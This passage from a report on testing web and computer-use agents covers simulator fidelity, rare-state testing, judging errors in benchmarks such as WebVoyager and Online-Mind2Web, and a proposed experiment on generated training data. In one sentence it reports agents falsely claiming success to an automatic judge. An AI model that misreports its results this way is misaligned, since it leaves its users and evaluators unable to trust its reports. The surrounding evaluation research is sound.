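$$\mathrm{FCR}\ge\frac{S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{real}}}{S_{\text{sim}}}$$

whenever the simulated rate is higher. Hashmi and colleagues' original form-filling agent passed 74.9% of its attempts on predicted pages and 25.56% in a real browser. If both figures cover the same tasks, at least 66% of its simulated passes would fail the stricter check in the browser. The WebChoreArena scores don't allow this calculation because no task appears in both sets.

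A low risk can also mislead, because a simulator that passes almost nothing has few chances to pass something that would fail in reality. A full report needs the number of passes and the number of cases that fail in simulation but succeed in reality.

Using a second simulator didn't help in the smart home. It agreed with the first on every trial that both could judge, and it marked as successful 21 trials in which the camera recorded a failure. Replica sites written by the same coding agent could likewise share errors, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either matches the real site.

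The gap can also vary greatly between sites. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the whole distribution of discrepancies instead of the average. For a scenario $\psi$, such as one website, let $p_\psi$ be the real success rate and $\hat q_\psi$ the simulated one. The discrepancy is $\Delta_\psi=L(p_\psi,\hat q_\psi)$, where $L$ could be the absolute difference. The quantile curve $V(\tau)$ gives the discrepancy that a share $\tau$ of scenarios stay below.

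Suppose the gap is 2 points on 95 sites and 60 points on the other five. The average gap is 4.9 points, but the curve jumps to 60 at its upper end. The average over the worst 5% of sites (the conditional value at risk) is also 60.

Since a few live runs can't pin down the real success rate on a site, the method calculates a confidence interval for it and uses the largest discrepancy consistent with that interval. The resulting curve comes with a guarantee for new scenarios, but its coverage can fall short of $\tau$ by up to

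$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{2m}}+\frac1m+\frac1{\bar\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(3m/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of scenarios, $1-\delta$ is the confidence in the guarantee, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average confidence level of the intervals. With 95% for both confidence levels and 136 websites, as many as Online-Mind2Web has, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.52. A limit meant to cover 90% of new sites would then be guaranteed to cover only 38%. With 10,000 sites the shortfall would still be 7 points. Actual coverage is probably better than this worst case, but no current test has enough websites to guarantee much about the worst 1%.

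Lin and colleagues tested the method on language models that simulate people's survey answers. To use it for web agents, developers would need repeated runs on many sites, both live and simulated.

### Why rare states escape tests

A test of ordinary sessions can easily miss a rare state. If the state occurs in a share $p$ of sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent sessions is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a state that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, 300 test sessions give

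$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%$$

A state that occurs in about one of every 1,000 sessions would probably not appear in a test with 300 tasks, the size of Online-Mind2Web. A test would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including the state at least once, and one appearance is too few to estimate how often the agent handles it correctly. An agent that runs a million sessions would meet the state about 1,000 times.

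A perfect score also leaves the failure rate uncertain. An agent that fails with probability $f$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-f)^n$. This probability is 5% when $f\approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is at most about 1%, which would be 10,000 failures in a million sessions.

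Testing a rare state takes far fewer sessions if the developer creates it deliberately. Suppose a developer starts 300 sessions with an expired login and the agent handles all of them. The failure rate in that state is then probably below 1%. If logins expire in one of every 1,000 real sessions, expired logins cause fewer than one failure per 100,000 sessions. Ordinary testing would need about 300,000 sessions without a failure to establish the same limit.

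The calculation requires an estimate of how often expired logins occur in real use, which a replica can't provide. It also requires the artificial expired login to behave like a real one. The 300 sessions should cover many sites, since repeating one login page 300 times mostly tests that page.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will trigger an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from these probabilities to a much larger number of queries. This method can forecast risks at a scale too large to test, but only if the test queries represent real ones. The researchers suggest drawing them from past usage or a small beta test. For a computer-use agent, the sample would also have to include real starting states and interfaces. For example, extrapolating from a test environment where logins never expire can't predict what happens when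 a login expires.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Even on live websites, the measured score can be wrong. Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. To check such results, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and had people judge the agents' attempts. Operator completed 61.3% of the benchmark's tasks and Browser Use 30.0%.

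Much of the difference came from easy tasks. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to believe agents that falsely reported success. With GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with people on 73.9% of attempts, whereas the best version of the new judge agreed on 87.0%. (These are old agents, far behind GPT-5.4's 83.4%.)

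*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) repairs the original WebVoyager test. Two people checked all 643 tasks. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, and about 15% asked for facts that a model might know without opening a website. Other tasks used the word "book" when the intended job was only to find a hotel. Results also depended on the country where the test was run, because sites change their layout by country and show European visitors mandatory cookie banners.

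The revised test specifies which website to use for each task and calculates dates automatically. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. Some of the overall drop comes from stricter rules, since an agent now fails if it finds the right answer on another website.

Live tests can also omit difficulties that agents would meet in real use. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection, even though an agent's users may well need those sites. This makes scores easier to compare, but removes one of the atypical states that replicas also lack.

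Errors in judging can create a gap or hide one. Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of true successes and a share $b$ of true failures. An agent with a true success rate $S$ then gets a measured score of

$$aS+b(1-S)$$

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on both a replica and the live site, a perfect checker on the replica gives a success rate of 60%. A live judge that marks 85% of successful runs ($a=0.85$) and 10% of failed runs ($b=0.10$) as successes gives 55%, which looks like a five-point sim-to-real gap.

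Checkers in simulated tests also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

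The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5% for OSWorld, 21.7% for WebArena and zero for the 24 runs from WorkArena, a test of business software. Dong and colleagues didn't examine runs marked as successes, so we can't tell from the audit whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low.

Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Miyai and colleagues reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found faults in the task or its scoring in about 134 of them. These make up roughly 20% of all the tasks they considered, which would limit scores to about 80%. If the mock sites have this limit and the live test doesn't, comparing the two scores will understate the sim-to-real gap.

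### An experiment to isolate the effect of generated data

None of these measures can show whether generated demonstrations caused an agent's failures. Answering that takes an experiment in which the training data are the only difference between the agents. To separate the effect of the teacher model from that of the replica, the experiment needs four training sets:

| | Live sites | Replica sites |
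|---|---|---|
| **People demonstrate** | Set A | Set B |
| **A teacher model demonstrates** | Set C | Set D |

All four sets would match in their requests, starting states, number of demonstrations and style of reasoning. Researchers would train copies of one base model on each set for the same number of updates, repeating the training several times because results vary between runs. Comparing A with C would show the effect of the teacher model, and comparing C with D the effect of the replica, which Microsoft's transfer experiment couldn't measure. *MolmoWeb*'s matched demonstrations are a good start on comparing people with a model.

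If the researchers keep only tasks that both people and the teacher completed, they can isolate the effect of how each performs a task. But a real pipeline also loses the tasks that its teacher fails. The researchers could measure that loss with a second version of set C, containing whatever the pipeline accepts from the same requests.

Every agent would then attempt the same new tasks on live sites on the same days, and people who didn't know which agent they were judging would score the results. Each agent would do each task with and without a disturbance. *StressWeb* already adds controlled disturbances to simulated sites. On a live site, researchers could clear the cookies, let a login expire, or use WAREX's method to delay a page or return an error. They couldn't make a flight sell out, so they would need to test that case on a replica of the site.

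Let $S_G$ and $S_H$ be the success rates of the agents trained on generated and human demonstrations. The extra harm that disturbances do to the agent trained on generated data is

$$\bigl(S_G^{\text{normal}}-S_G^{\text{disturbed}}\bigr)-\bigl(S_H^{\text{normal}}-S_H^{\text{disturbed}}\bigr)$$

Suppose disturbances lower the first agent's success rate from 70% to 52% and the second's from 60% to 50%. The first agent's drop is 8 points larger (18 − 10), so generated data made it more fragile. It still succeeds more often than the second agent both with and without disturbances, so the researchers should report all four success rates as well as the difference.

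The experiment would have to be large. If success rates are near 50% and runs are independent, each agent would need about 780 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 3,100 for a 5-point difference. Using the same tasks throughout should reduce these numbers, because differences in task difficulty would partly cancel out. The scores should count single attempts, not the best of several.
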